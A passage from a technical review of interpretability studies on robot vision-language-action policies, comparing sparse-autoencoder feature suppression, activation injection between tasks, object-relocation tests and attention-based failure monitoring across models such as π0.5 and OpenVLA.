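The next step groups keyframes of the same kind. Grouping by position alone would mix grasps with releases at nearly the same place, so Jin and colleagues give each keyframe a vector that combines an embedding of five camera frames, the gripper's position, whether the gripper is open, and how much of the rollout has passed. The images have the largest weight and time the smallest. Within each task, they cluster keyframes with similar vectors and discard any cluster that appears in fewer than half of the rollouts. In the bowl task, one remaining cluster might contain the grasps. Each suite has between 35 and 61 clusters after this filtering.

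For OpenVLA, a vision-language model then writes a short phrase for each cluster, such as "gripper closes on the bowl". The phrase describes the cluster, not a feature, and the later steps don't use it.

### From an event to a feature

Jin and colleagues trained their SAEs on the activations of single tokens from 50 rollouts per task, whereas Swann and colleagues had averaged the tokens first. Jin and colleagues used BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features for a whole batch of tokens. Suppose the encoder produces 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for one token and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 for another. TopK with a *k* of 2 keeps two values for each token. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which gives the first token three features and the second token one. These SAEs average 64 active features per token.

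To score a feature, Jin and colleagues average its activity over the tokens of each time step and take the five steps on either side of a keyframe. They compare this trace with three shapes: a pulse that peaks at the keyframe, a step up and a step down. At δ steps from the keyframe, the pulse is 1 − |δ|/6. The step up is −1 before the keyframe and +1 from the keyframe on. They shift each shape to an average of zero and scale it to length one. The score is the dot product of the shape and the trace, with negative values set to zero.

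Suppose a feature is inactive until the gripper closes and then stays at strength 1. It scores about 1.65 for the step up, 0.26 for the pulse and zero for the step down. A feature that stays at strength 10 throughout scores zero for all three, because only changes count. For comparison, Jin and colleagues also ranked features by their average activity near keyframes and by their average activity over all time steps. The constant feature would rank far above the first one in both.

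The main experiment averages each feature's score over all events in a suite before choosing which features to suppress. A feature that responds only to grasps can therefore rank below one that responds moderately to every event. The selected features are tied to events in general, and the procedure doesn't label any of them with a specific event such as "gripper closes".

In the last step, Jin and colleagues multiply the feature's weight by a factor α while the robot moves, and keep the reconstruction error, as Stevens and colleagues do. Setting α to zero removes the feature's contribution from the activation.

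### What the SAEs preserve

Before suppressing any features, Jin and colleagues replaced the policy's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and let the robot attempt the tasks. In π0.5, success stayed at or above 95.8% at every tested layer, close to the normal rate. In OpenVLA, it fell from 68.0% to 34.8% at layer 31, the last layer, and to almost zero at layers 0, 16 and 24. The SAE at layer 16 explained 99.9% of the variance in the activations, so explained variance, a common measure of SAE quality, is a poor predictor of whether the robot will still work.

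Jin and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's failures to its action tokens. A small error can move an action value into a different bin, and the failed rollouts typically ended with the arm almost motionless. The camera image then stopped changing, so nothing prompted the policy to move again. At layer 31, which they used for their other OpenVLA experiments, only about 8% of the SAE's 32,768 features were ever active. That is roughly 2,600 features, fewer than the activation's 4,096 coordinates. Suppressing features doesn't change the unreconstructed part of the activation, so it can still fairly test the features in the dictionary. But the policy evidently needs information that the dictionary leaves out.

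### Success rates after suppression

The table gives success rates in per cent after suppressing one feature for the whole rollout. Each value averages the results for the top five features for OpenVLA or the top three for π0.5. The random features come from those active in at least one rollout and not at the top of any ranking.

| Policy and layer | Unmodified | Ranked by events | Ranked by activity near events | Ranked by overall activity | Random |
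|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.7–96.8 | 94.2–96.0 | 94.7–96.7 | 94.0–96.7 | 95.8–96.3 |
| π0.5 action expert, 0 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.7 |
| π0.5 action expert, 5 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 73.0 |
| π0.5 action expert, 11 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
| π0.5 action expert, 17 | 96.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 89.3 |

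The OpenVLA result is the best evidence for the event ranking. Removing the features linked to events did much more damage than removing those with the highest average activity, even though removing a very active feature changes the activation more than removing a weakly active one. The timing of a feature's activity therefore helps identify features that matter to this policy. Removing the top three features caused nearly all of the damage.

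In π0.5's action expert, the event ranking has no such advantage, since suppressing the features chosen by the other two rankings also stops the robot almost completely. The random features are a weak control here because many of them may be only slightly active, so suppressing them would hardly change the activation.

Single features in the backbone had almost no effect. Jin and colleagues then suppressed 16 random active features at once. On the Goal suite, success fell to 8% at layer 0 but stayed at 96% at layer 16. A change at layer 16 can reach the action expert only through the keys and values of the one remaining layer, so the lack of an effect there doesn't show that the features carry no useful information.

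### A specific role or general damage

If a feature represents the gripper closing, suppressing it should spoil the grasp and leave the approach intact. A lower success rate can't show that only the grasp was affected, because a robot that misses the bowl and one that swings its arm wildly both count as failures. In one OpenVLA example, suppressing feature 19249 in a task with a box of cream cheese disrupted finding, grasping and placing the target, which looks more like broad damage than the loss of one event.

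Jin and colleagues tested on LIBERO-10 whether a feature's effect is specific to the task its event came from. For each of 30 event clusters per policy, they suppressed the feature that scored highest for that event, both in the original task and in a different one. OpenVLA's success rate fell by 17.8 percentage points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. For the action expert, with features reduced to 70% of their strength, the drops were 24.0 and 26.9 points. Jin and colleagues suggest that the features serve movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping. That is plausible, but the same result would occur if suppression damaged the policy in general. A better test would record which phase of the movement fails first.

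They also compared SAE features with other directions, keeping the size of the activation change equal at every step. In layer 17 of the action expert, success was 99% without a change, 77% with an SAE feature reduced to 60% of its strength, 79.5% with a principal component and 89% with a random direction. Nearly half of the loss from the SAE feature would therefore be expected from any change of that size, and the difference between the SAE feature and the principal component is within the margin of error. In OpenVLA, none of these changes had a clear effect, so we can't tell from this test whether the larger drop under full suppression depends on using SAE features.

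Jin and colleagues suppressed one feature in layer 17 of π0.5's expert for all or part of a rollout, using 12 tasks with starting states from which the unmodified policy had succeeded. Success was 16.7% when they suppressed the feature throughout, 71.1% when they suppressed it only in the last 30 steps, and 58.3% when they suppressed it only in an earlier 30-step period when it was most active. Suppression in the earlier period reduced success more than suppression in the last 30 steps in some tasks and less in others. In two tasks, the policy succeeded every time even with the feature suppressed throughout, so a high event score doesn't guarantee that the policy needs the feature.

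Changes that leave the task intact are more informative. Amplifying one event-ranked feature in the action expert by half made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 centimetres higher than normal, and all 20 rollouts succeeded, which general damage would not explain. But amplifying a randomly chosen feature in another task increased the lift by 6.1 centimetres, with 30 successes out of 30, so finding such a feature did not require the event ranking. In another experiment with new starting states, a different event-ranked feature increased a bowl's lift by only 0.9 centimetres, and one for lifting a milk carton did no better than a random feature. Amplifying the bowl feature did not produce a higher lift when the instruction had nothing to do with manipulation.

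### The ALOHA arm

Jin and colleagues also ran a fine-tuned π0.5 on one arm of a Mobile ALOHA robot. They instructed the policy to approach either red or yellow chips and balanced the layouts so that it could not succeed by repeating one path. They limited the strength of the edits because strong ones could cause large and dangerous movements.

At layer 17 of the action expert, stronger suppression of the selected features left the gripper farther from the chips named in the instruction. The effects at earlier layers were noisier. The features evidently influence a real arm, but the greater distance could mean that the policy no longer followed the colour or that it moved less accurately in general. Jin and colleagues do not claim reliable control over which colour the arm approaches.

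They tried Häon and colleagues' method on the same robot, holding neurons for "red" or "yellow" in π0.5's backbone at a fixed strength. Over ten rollouts per condition, the results overlapped with those for random vectors, while naming the colour in the instruction worked better. This may be because the original real-robot tests used a different policy, π0-FAST.

### Random baselines

Critics of SAEs have asked whether the usual tests can distinguish a good dictionary from a poor one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations with 100 coordinates from 3,200 known directions, about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions, while the older TopK method recovered 99.9% of them. When some directions were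 much rarer, as is more realistic, TopK recovered 43% and the other methods 7 to 9%. These percentages don't apply directly to Jin and colleagues' dictionaries, which are much smaller relative to their activations, but the result is a reason to repeat Jin and colleagues' analysis with TopK.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a language model while keeping every direction close to a random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a normal BatchTopK SAE, and did equally well in tests that edit the model's factual answers. The restriction was fairly loose, since each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees. With completely fixed random directions, the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Training therefore improves the directions, but a good score alone is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. The researchers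 present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of SAEs.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random parameters. In many settings, automatic descriptions of the SAE features were about as accurate as they were for trained models. However, the features became less tied to single words in later layers only in the trained models.

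This criticism applies to event scores. The camera image changes when a gripper lifts a bowl, and even an untrained network's activations would reflect some of that change. An SAE trained on those activations could then contain features that score well for the event. Jin and colleagues did not train an SAE on an untrained policy or an SAE with fixed random directions. Their suppression experiments are stronger evidence than the scores because they show that the trained policy depends on some of the selected features.

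### How far to trust a feature's name

Studies of image models, which are closer to robot policies, disagree about how interpretable SAE features are. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) checked whether SAE features of the image model DINOv2 matched categories in a dictionary of concepts. Of 491,520 features, 479 covered more than 99% of the classes in a category, such as whales or woodwind instruments, compared with six of the same number of random vectors. This is far better than chance, but it is only about one feature in a thousand.

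In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe features and then predict their activity on image patches from written captions. Their SAEs explained between 89 and 99% of the variance, but the average correlation between predicted and real activity ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Other measures of interpretability agreed poorly with this score and with one another. Some of the scores may be low because the captions leave out visual detail. In a small survey, people's scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Larger dictionaries do not reliably help, since *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) found that they can make features match human concepts less well.

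A name is also of limited use if the feature responds erratically. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing a single token in a language model's input could often change which features were active, with little effect on the model's own activations. Jin and colleagues did not test how features respond to small, deliberate changes to the camera image or the instruction. They also did not test whether a feature's event name predicts its activity in new rollouts, a check that a later section describes for another set of robot features.

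To test whether the results survive retraining, three SAEs were trained separately at layer 17 of the action expert. On the Goal suite, suppressing their top features lowered success by 67 to 89 percentage points, from starting states not used to rank the features. But when features were matched by direction, any two SAEs shared at most two of their top five. The drop in success is therefore reproducible, but which features get named depends a good deal on the SAE's random initialization.

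## Transplanting activations between tasks in six robot policies

Jin and colleagues changed the strength of single features without changing the robot's task. Grant and colleagues argue that such edits cannot explain a common failure, in which the arm reaches for where an object used to be. The policy may be aiming at the object but getting its position wrong, or replaying a path to a fixed place. In the training data, a can of soup is almost always in the same spot, so a feature that is active when the arm approaches the can fits either explanation. Amplifying the feature would send the arm to that spot in both cases.

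To distinguish between the two explanations, they recorded a policy's activations during one task and inserted them into the same policy while it was doing another task in a different scene. If the activations represent a goal that the policy still has to locate, the arm's movement should depend on the new scene. If they represent a path, the arm should follow that path regardless of what is on the table.

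### Activation injection

The recorded task is the source, and the task in the robot's current instruction is the destination. At every time step *t* of the destination rollout, Grant and colleagues overwrite the residual stream at chosen layers with the recorded one:

xₜ(destination) ← xₜ(source)

The π0.5 experiments inject recorded activations at layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, for all 50 action positions. The policy continues without injection if the rollout outlasts the recording, which happened in fewer than 5% of episodes.

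They tested π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and three other VLA models. X-VLA has 0.9 billion parameters and generates actions in a single 24-layer transformer. SmolVLA has 450 million parameters and an action expert whose layers alternate between reading from the backbone and attending to the expert's own action tokens. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 generates actions in a 16-layer transformer that reads from a frozen vision-language model. The sixth policy, ACT, takes no instruction and was meant as a control, but the injection did not change its actions at all, so it adds nothing to the comparison.

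### The override rate and the tie band

The override rate measures how often the injected activations win. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two actions, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Grant and colleagues compute

Δ = cos(injected action, source action) − cos(injected action, destination action)

where the destination action comes from a rollout without injection. A Δ above 0.05 counts as an override and a Δ below −0.05 as the destination's own behaviour. Values in between form the tie band, which the main rate leaves out. If the injected action has similarities of 0.90 and 0.30, it is an override, but with 0.81 and 0.79 it is a tie. The formula applies to single time steps, although the published rates count episodes.

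Leaving out ties makes sense because two reaching movements over the same table are often alike, but it can remove most of the data. The results table includes a second rate that keeps the ties and counts every Δ above zero as an override. All values are percentages.

| Policy | Override, without ties | Override, with ties | Success at the instructed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 2.6 |
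| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4 | 77.9 | 5.0 |
| X-VLA | 99.8 | 39.5 or 52.8 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 52.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |

Only π0.5 has a high override rate that does not depend on the tie band. For X-VLA, 60% of the comparisons were ties. Nearly all the others favoured the source task, so the rate without ties is 99.8%. Almost none of the ties favoured it, so including them lowers the rate to 39.5%. A measure based on the gripper's velocity gives 52.8%. When Grant and colleagues injected random directions into π0.5, between 45 and 50% of episodes counted as overrides with ties included. If the chance rate is similar for X-VLA, its result is not evidence that the source task took over.

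GR00T's lower figure also uses the gripper's velocity, and since only 5.6% of its episodes were ties, the change of measure must explain most of the drop. The injection reliably stops GR00T from doing its own task but seldom makes the gripper follow the source. SmolVLA's 52.1% averages two experiments: 78.6% for injection into the action expert and 25.6% for injection into the backbone. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to its alternating layers. But for technical reasons they replaced only the feed-forward network's contribution there and left the rest of the residual stream in place, so the injection was also weaker.

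Cosine similarity compares directions but not positions, so a check on π0.5 used dynamic time warping, which measures the distance between two paths while allowing one to run faster than the other. The injected path was closer to the source path in 91% of episodes on the Goal suite and 86% on Spatial, but in only 46% of the 24 episodes on LIBERO-10, where injection often cut the rollout short. When the recorded steps were injected in random order, 87% of episodes still counted as overrides, so a high override rate doesn't mean that the arm retraced the source path.

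### What the last two layers contain

Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 runs a coordinate-bound motor program, a computation that repeats a path fixed in the workspace regardless of the scene. The 99.6% result is much weaker evidence for this than it appears, because layers 16 and 17 are the last two of the action expert's 18 layers (numbered from 0). Only a small output operation follows layer 17, and it does not attend to the image or the instruction. At any step where the recording replaces layer 17's output, the new scene can therefore no longer affect the movement.

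The experiment is therefore close to playing back a recorded movement. Each action is a change in the gripper's position, so repeating the actions from the same starting pose brings the gripper to the same coordinates. A policy that located every object perfectly would behave the same way under this injection, because its last layer would also contain the movement it had computed for the source scene. The result shows that the last layers contain a finished movement, but not how the policy chose it.

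The control experiments don't resolve this. A random direction of the same size produced no preference for the source, so the content of the recording matters, but it would also matter if the policy were only playing back a recorded movement. The team also fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 episodes and found overrides in 54 of 54 rollouts each time. Playback would work equally well after any amount of training, so this result can't show whether more data makes the policy rely less on old positions. When the team mixed recorded and live activations in equal parts, 34 of 35 episodes followed the source, compared with 4 of 35 when the recording made up a quarter. A better test would take activations from a stage before the policy has computed the movement and inject them into a scene where the object has moved.

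### Replays on a UR10e arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the injection on a UR10e, an industrial arm, with a copy of π0.5 fine-tuned on 335 recordings of seven table-top tasks. This policy succeeded in 76% of ordinary trials. They used two tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one, and injected activations from each into the other.

For the physical test, the team also had to reuse the recorded run's random starting numbers. Flow matching turns these numbers into an action through a series of changes, and injection repeats the changes from the recorded run, so a different starting point leads to a different action. If the recorded run started at 0.2 and ended at 0.5, it added 0.3. A new run that starts at −0.6 and adds the same 0.3 ends at −0.3. The team had not matched the random numbers in the simulated experiments, and in two test draws the resulting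 errors were 2.18 and 3.73, for an action of size 1.03. With matched random numbers, the simulated policy reproduced the source action exactly.

When the instruction was about the toy but the injected activations came from the block task, the arm performed the block task in all 26 trials. In the opposite direction, it performed the toy task in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it, then did something else. Without injection, the arm never performed the source task in 49 trials, and with a random direction injected, it did so once in 48.

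The team then moved the source object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the injected arm went to the old position, where it closed its gripper on nothing or picked up the wrong block if one was there. Without injection, the same policy went to the object's new position when given the source task's instruction. Grant and colleagues give no count for these uninjected trials, but they accept that the attachment to coordinates comes from the injected program. So on this arm, at least for moves of this size, "coordinate-bound" describes the recording and not the policy in normal operation.

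### Moved objects without injection

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured normal operation directly. They moved objects in LIBERO and recorded where the gripper first closed. They call it a reach if the gripper first closed on the requested object. In one experiment, they moved the bowl, the cream cheese and the wine bottle in the Goal suite to a total of 18 new positions and left the old places empty. The table gives the percentage of rollouts in which the arm reached the moved object.

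| Policy | Moved under 20 cm | 20–30 cm | Over 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100 | 55 | 24 |
| π0-FAST | 80 | 50 | 3 |
| π0 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The result for short distances agrees with what the uninjected UR10e did. It also shows that the override rate doesn't reliably predict normal behaviour. SmolVLA had the lowest override rate without ties but almost never reached a moved object, while π0.5 had one of the highest and reached moved objects more often than any other policy in the table. Reaching the object didn't guarantee success, and π0.5 completed only 47.5% of the tasks when the object was moved less than 20 centimetres.

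A harder test swaps the requested object with another one, so that its old place is occupied. π0.5 then reached the requested object in only 42 of 200 episodes, and five other policies almost never did. To find out why the arm returns to the old place, Zhang and colleagues left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA mostly carried on with the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been during training. In these three policies, the instruction changes the arm's destination, but to a place learned in training rather than the object's current one.

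In π0.5, information about the object's new position has some influence on the movement. Zhang and colleagues showed this with attention knockouts on the 200 episodes with swapped objects. By the stricter count they used for this test, the unmodified policy reached the object in 29 episodes. Blocking the image patches from attending to the instruction reduced this to zero, while blocking the action tokens from attending to the instruction directly raised it to 64. General damage could explain the decrease but not the increase. Apparently, the direct connection steers the arm to the old position and the route through the image patches steers it to the new one. When objects are in their usual places, both routes lead to the same position, and the policy reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct connection blocked.

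Zhang and colleagues used this to correct the policy without retraining it. At each step of flow matching, they compute how much each route contributes to the predicted change v, by blocking it and taking the difference. They then use

v′ = v + 5v₁ − v₂

where v₁ is the contribution of the route through the image patches and v₂ that of the direct connection. Across the Object suite with swapped objects, reaches rose from 22.0% to 52.6% and completed tasks from 16.6% to 40.8%. In the original LIBERO scenes, success fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. They had chosen the factor of 5 partly on starting states that they also used in the evaluation, but the gain is large, and a policy with no usable information about new positions could not have achieved it.

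"Coordinate-bound" is an overstatement for π0.5. The policy strongly tends to return to familiar places, and it usually goes there instead of to the object when the object has moved far or something else occupies its old place. The term suits OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA better.

### Success without an instruction

Grant and colleagues also used what they call counterfactual prompting, changing the instruction while keeping the scene fixed. A probe could identify the kind of prompt with over 99% accuracy in every policy that takes instructions, yet OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed an instruction on the Object suite. The other policies vary widely in how much they need one. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent with the correct instruction, followed by the rate with no instruction.

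| Policy | Object | Goal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 / 96 | 98 / 12 | 92 / 58 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93 / 70 | 97 / 0 | not reported |
| X-VLA | 100 / 60 | 94 / 10 | 98 / 48 |
| π0.5 | 91 / 32 | 93 / 6 | 91 / 55 |
| SmolVLA | 89 / 0 | not reported | not reported |

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies use language only when the scene does not show which task to do. This explains why performance drops most on the Goal suite, where all tasks share one scene, in each of the four policies tested on it, but not why success on the Object suite ranges from 0 to 96%, since its scenes are equally informative for all five policies.

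An empty prompt removes information, but it is also unlike any input the policy received in training. SmolVLA failed in all 12 rollouts with an empty, one-word or irrelevant prompt and succeeded in 11 of 12 with the right one, so unfamiliar prompts may simply make this version of the model fail. Another version, trained on the simulated benchmark MetaWorld, succeeded in 82% of easy tasks without a prompt and 85% with one. The rates for π0.5 and SmolVLA are also less certain than one would expect from 500 rollouts per cell, because all 50 rollouts of a task began from the same starting state.

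Nonsense instructions have less effect on some policies. Zhou and colleagues gave a policy random letters as its instruction, and it picked up the salad dressing along nearly the same path as before. π0.5 also did a task in 29 of 30 rollouts when told not to do it, slightly more often than with the normal instruction.

In another test, changing the object's name in the instruction did not significantly change where π0.5's gripper ended up. Grant and colleagues infer that the name gets the policy to act but doesn't determine where the gripper goes. Zhang and colleagues found that names redirect π0.5, although often to an outdated place. The two results are compatible, at least on the Object suite, because every task there ends at the basket. The gripper would end up in much the same position whichever object it had picked up, but the place where it first closed would differ.

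### Which words affect the action expert

Success rates can't show small effects of wording on a robot's movements. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for such effects in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a later version of NVIDIA's model. They took 10,000 time steps from recorded LIBERO-10 demonstrations and changed only the instruction. Some new instructions used synonyms or more general words ("container" for "basket"). Others reversed a direction ("right" for "left"), named an object absent from the scene, such as a kayak, or were left empty.

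Their main method, activation patching, is a more selective version of injection. They run the model with the altered instruction, replace the activation at one layer with the one from the original instruction, and measure how much closer the predicted movement comes to the demonstrated one. Because this requires a new run for every layer, they first estimated the effects with attribution patching:

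effect ≈ (a_original − a_altered) · g

Here *a* is the activation and *g* is the gradient, or how fast the error changes as the activation changes. The estimate is exact only if the error changes at a constant rate between the two activations.

Reversed directions and empty prompts had strong effects in both models, while synonyms and absent objects had weak ones. This fits the idea that language matters most when the scene alone doesn't determine the task. With two plates on the table, "left" and "right" call for different movements. If the prompt names a kayak and there is none in view, the policy can still follow the task that the scene suggests.

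In GR00T N1.7, the estimated effects were concentrated in about the first ten of 32 layers. In π0.5, they appeared in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12, but these locations are unreliable. The estimates correlated with real activation patching at 0.946 in GR00T and only 0.089 in π0.5, and for reversed directions in π0.5 the two methods often disagreed even on the sign. Activation patching also gave large effects in π0.5, so the finding that directions matter there still holds.

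Wulff and Cangelosi see their results as complementing those of Grant and colleagues, whom they cite as showing that fine-tuned policies work almost entirely from vision. That reading is too strong for π0.5, which succeeds in only 6% of Goal rollouts without an instruction. Their own study is also limited because no robot moved, and they compared every prediction with the original demonstration. A large effect after swapping "left" and "right" therefore shows that the word influences the predicted movement, but not that the arm would go to the other plate.

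### Backbone and action expert

Grant and colleagues propose that the vision-language backbone selects the goal and the action expert turns it into a movement. In the experiment that best supports this, they replaced the instruction with function words of the same length, then tried to restore the goal by editing the backbone's activations at the positions of those words. On the Goal suite, π0.5 completed the intended task in 139 of 150 rollouts with the real instruction and 12 with the function words. Adding a single direction at layer 2 of the backbone raised this to 113. A random direction of the same size gave 6, and an edit computed for another task gave 2.

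Similar edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, though each model needed a different form of edit. In SmolVLA, for example, the edit had to differ from one word position to the next. In OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate backbone, similar edits had almost no effect. The team computed each edit from rollouts in the same scene, so these experiments show that the backbone carries the choice of task. They don't show whether that choice refers to an object or a place.

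In an earlier experiment on the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded in 6% of rollouts with an empty prompt and in 80% when the team injected backbone activations recorded under the correct instruction. The team presents this as evidence that vision dominates. But the recorded activations contain the instruction as well as the image, so the recovery could equally come from the restored instruction.

The evidence about the action expert is less clear. In SmolVLA, linear probes recovered far more about the physical state of the scene from the expert than from the backbone. In π0.5, probes identified the task with up to 76% accuracy from the backbone and 66% from the expert, so the expert also contains much information about the goal.

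Injecting activations into the expert tended to send the arm to the wrong place, while injecting them into the backbone tended to make it stall. Grant and colleagues suggest using this difference to diagnose failures, so that a confident movement to the wrong place would point to the expert. They derived this rule from failures they caused themselves, and it may not identify the source of a natural one. Zhang and colleagues studied confident but mistaken reaches to old positions, which depend on how the expert reads the instruction from the backbone.

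### Averaging tokens before training an SAE

Swann and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens in a time step before training their SAEs. Grant and colleagues tested how such averaging affects a robot's behaviour. They trained one set of SAEs on single action tokens and another on the average of all action tokens, then replaced the policy's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions while the robot attempted the tasks. The table gives the average success rates in per cent over all tested layers.

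| Policy | Unmodified | SAE on single tokens | SAE on averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, action expert | 89.9 | 81.3 | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4 | 80.1 | 7.3 |
| X-VLA | 95.2 | 50.6 | 80.4 |
| GR00T N1.5, action layers | 83.9 | 80.0 | 82.6 |
| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 |

π0.5 almost stops working even though the reconstruction error is at most 5% of the variance. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a policy plans two movements at a time, an approach and then a grasp, and each has an activation with two coordinates. The first coordinate represents the scene, with 10 for one kitchen and −10 for another. The second represents the phase of the movement, with 1 for "approach" and −1 for "grasp".

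| Scene | Approach token | Grasp token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kitchen | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | (10, 0) |
| Second kitchen | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) | (−10, 0) |

The first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. Replacing both tokens with their average keeps 100/101, or 99%, of the variance, but it makes the tokens identical, so the policy loses the information it needs to close the gripper at the right time. An SAE trained on averages could even appear perfect, since it only has to reproduce (10, 0) and (−10, 0).

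Replacement write-back puts the reconstruction in place of the original activation. Residual write-back keeps the original and adds only the change that an edit makes to the reconstruction. Stevens and colleagues do this by adding the reconstruction error back. If a researcher raises the scene coordinate by 2 in the example's first kitchen, replacement turns both tokens into (12, 0), while residual write-back gives (12, 1) and (12, −1), preserving the phase.

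With residual write-back, the success rate for averaged SAEs rose from 0 to 73% in OpenVLA-OFT, from 2 to 82% in GR00T and from 3 to 100% in X-VLA, each in a single test. Grant and colleagues did not run this test on π0.5. If the researcher changes no feature, residual write-back leaves the activation as it was, so a high success rate would then be weak evidence of the SAE's quality.

These tests also cast doubt on the result for X-VLA. Replacement with an averaged SAE gave 3% success here but 80% in the main comparison, which also used replacement. According to the paper's introduction, X-VLA and GR00T's action layers tolerate averaging only with residual write-back. The difference is unexplained, so it is unclear whether averaging helps X-VLA. The lack of effect on SmolVLA may be due to the intervention, which again replaced only the feed-forward contribution and could have left information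 about each token in the rest of the residual stream.

Averaging tokens also harmed π0.5 when the SAEs had 32 or 128 active features instead of 64. SAEs trained on single tokens preserved 65% success, while those trained on averaged tokens preserved 3%. A dictionary trained on averages cannot contain features for the differences between tokens, which supports the concern that the method of Swann and colleagues favours features of whole scenes. This does not invalidate their steering experiments, which added directions to the existing activations and so kept those differences.

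In π0.5's backbone, averaged SAEs failed completely up to layer 12 but preserved 60 to 85% success at layers 14 to 17. Grant and colleagues suggest this is because late backbone activations vary little between tokens. A simpler explanation is that the action expert receives little or nothing from these layers' outputs, as Jin and colleagues' results for layers 16 and 17 indicate.

### Removing single features

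Grant and colleagues also used residual write-back to remove single features that they had linked to 79 concepts, such as "open", "push" or "bowl". To find these features, they took the difference between a feature's average activity in tasks with and without the concept, divided it by the standard deviation, and multiplied the result by how often the feature was active.

Removing a feature often left task success unchanged. This happened in 92% of concept-task combinations for OpenVLA-OFT, 82% for X-VLA, 59% for GR00T, 54% for π0.5 and 28% for SmolVLA. Grant and colleagues infer that several features represent each concept, so the others can make up for a missing one. Alternatively, the policy may not use the feature at all, and removing one feature at a time cannot distinguish these explanations. Removing groups of related features would help, if the researchers compared the results with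 those for random groups of the same size.

When removal has an effect in π0.5's action expert, the effect is often drastic. At most layers, at least 40% of the combinations lowered success by 50 percentage points or more. The same was true of GR00T's action layers, but in the other three policies, drops this large occurred in fewer than 10% of combinations at almost every layer. Jin and colleagues likewise found that suppressing one strongly active feature in π0.5's expert could stop the robot.

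The features that were easiest to name did not always matter most to the robot's success. On the Object suite, Grant and colleagues removed features chosen for being linked to a concept, which left π0.5's success rate at 93%. Removing features chosen for tracking the robot's movements lowered it by 14 percentage points.

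## Stopping a robot when its attention departs from successful runs

Attention doesn't have to explain a policy's behaviour to be useful for monitoring, as long as it looks different when a rollout is failing.

Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, found a difference of this kind between policies. They trained small policies for ten simulated tasks, using a range of pretrained encoders to process the camera image, and tested them with new lighting and new tabletop textures. For the seven transformer encoders, they measured the share of attention on the robot and the task's objects, and the entropy of the attention map, which is higher when attention is more spread out. Success in the changed scenes correlated at 0.81 with attention on the robot and objects, and at −0.87 with entropy.

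These correlations compare encoders, but a monitor has to distinguish between rollouts of one policy. Suppose an encoder puts 70% of its attention on the robot and objects, and its policy succeeds in 60% of rollouts. The 70% figure may help an engineer choose between encoders, but it can't be used to predict which rollouts will fail. Tsagkas and colleagues also measured attention on expert demonstrations rather than rollouts, so their values don't reflect how any particular rollout went.

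The correlation also doesn't show that better attention causes better performance. *GazeAct* (2026) tests this by training a VLA model to attend to where human operators looked while guiding the robot. Success on a real robot rose from 40.3% to 50.3% when the scene changed, and from 55.8% to 66.8% when it didn't. Directing attention during training therefore seems to help, but the gains were similar in both cases, so the result doesn't show a particular benefit for robustness.

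In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded one attention head of the π0.5 policy during 80 rollouts of long LIBERO tasks with an added obstacle, of which 44 succeeded. Early attention on the target object separated successes from failures better than entropy, which measures how spread out the head's attention is (AUROC 0.93 versus 0.76). After they corrected for the object's area in the image, the AUROC was 0.89 for attention on the target and 0.55 for attention on the destination, which did not matter yet.

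However, the "early" period lasted until the robot picked up the first object or a third of the episode had passed, whichever came first. Nobody can know when a third of the episode has passed until it ends. Failed rollouts also tend to last longer, so the length of the "early" period may depend on the outcome.

### From an attention map to four channels

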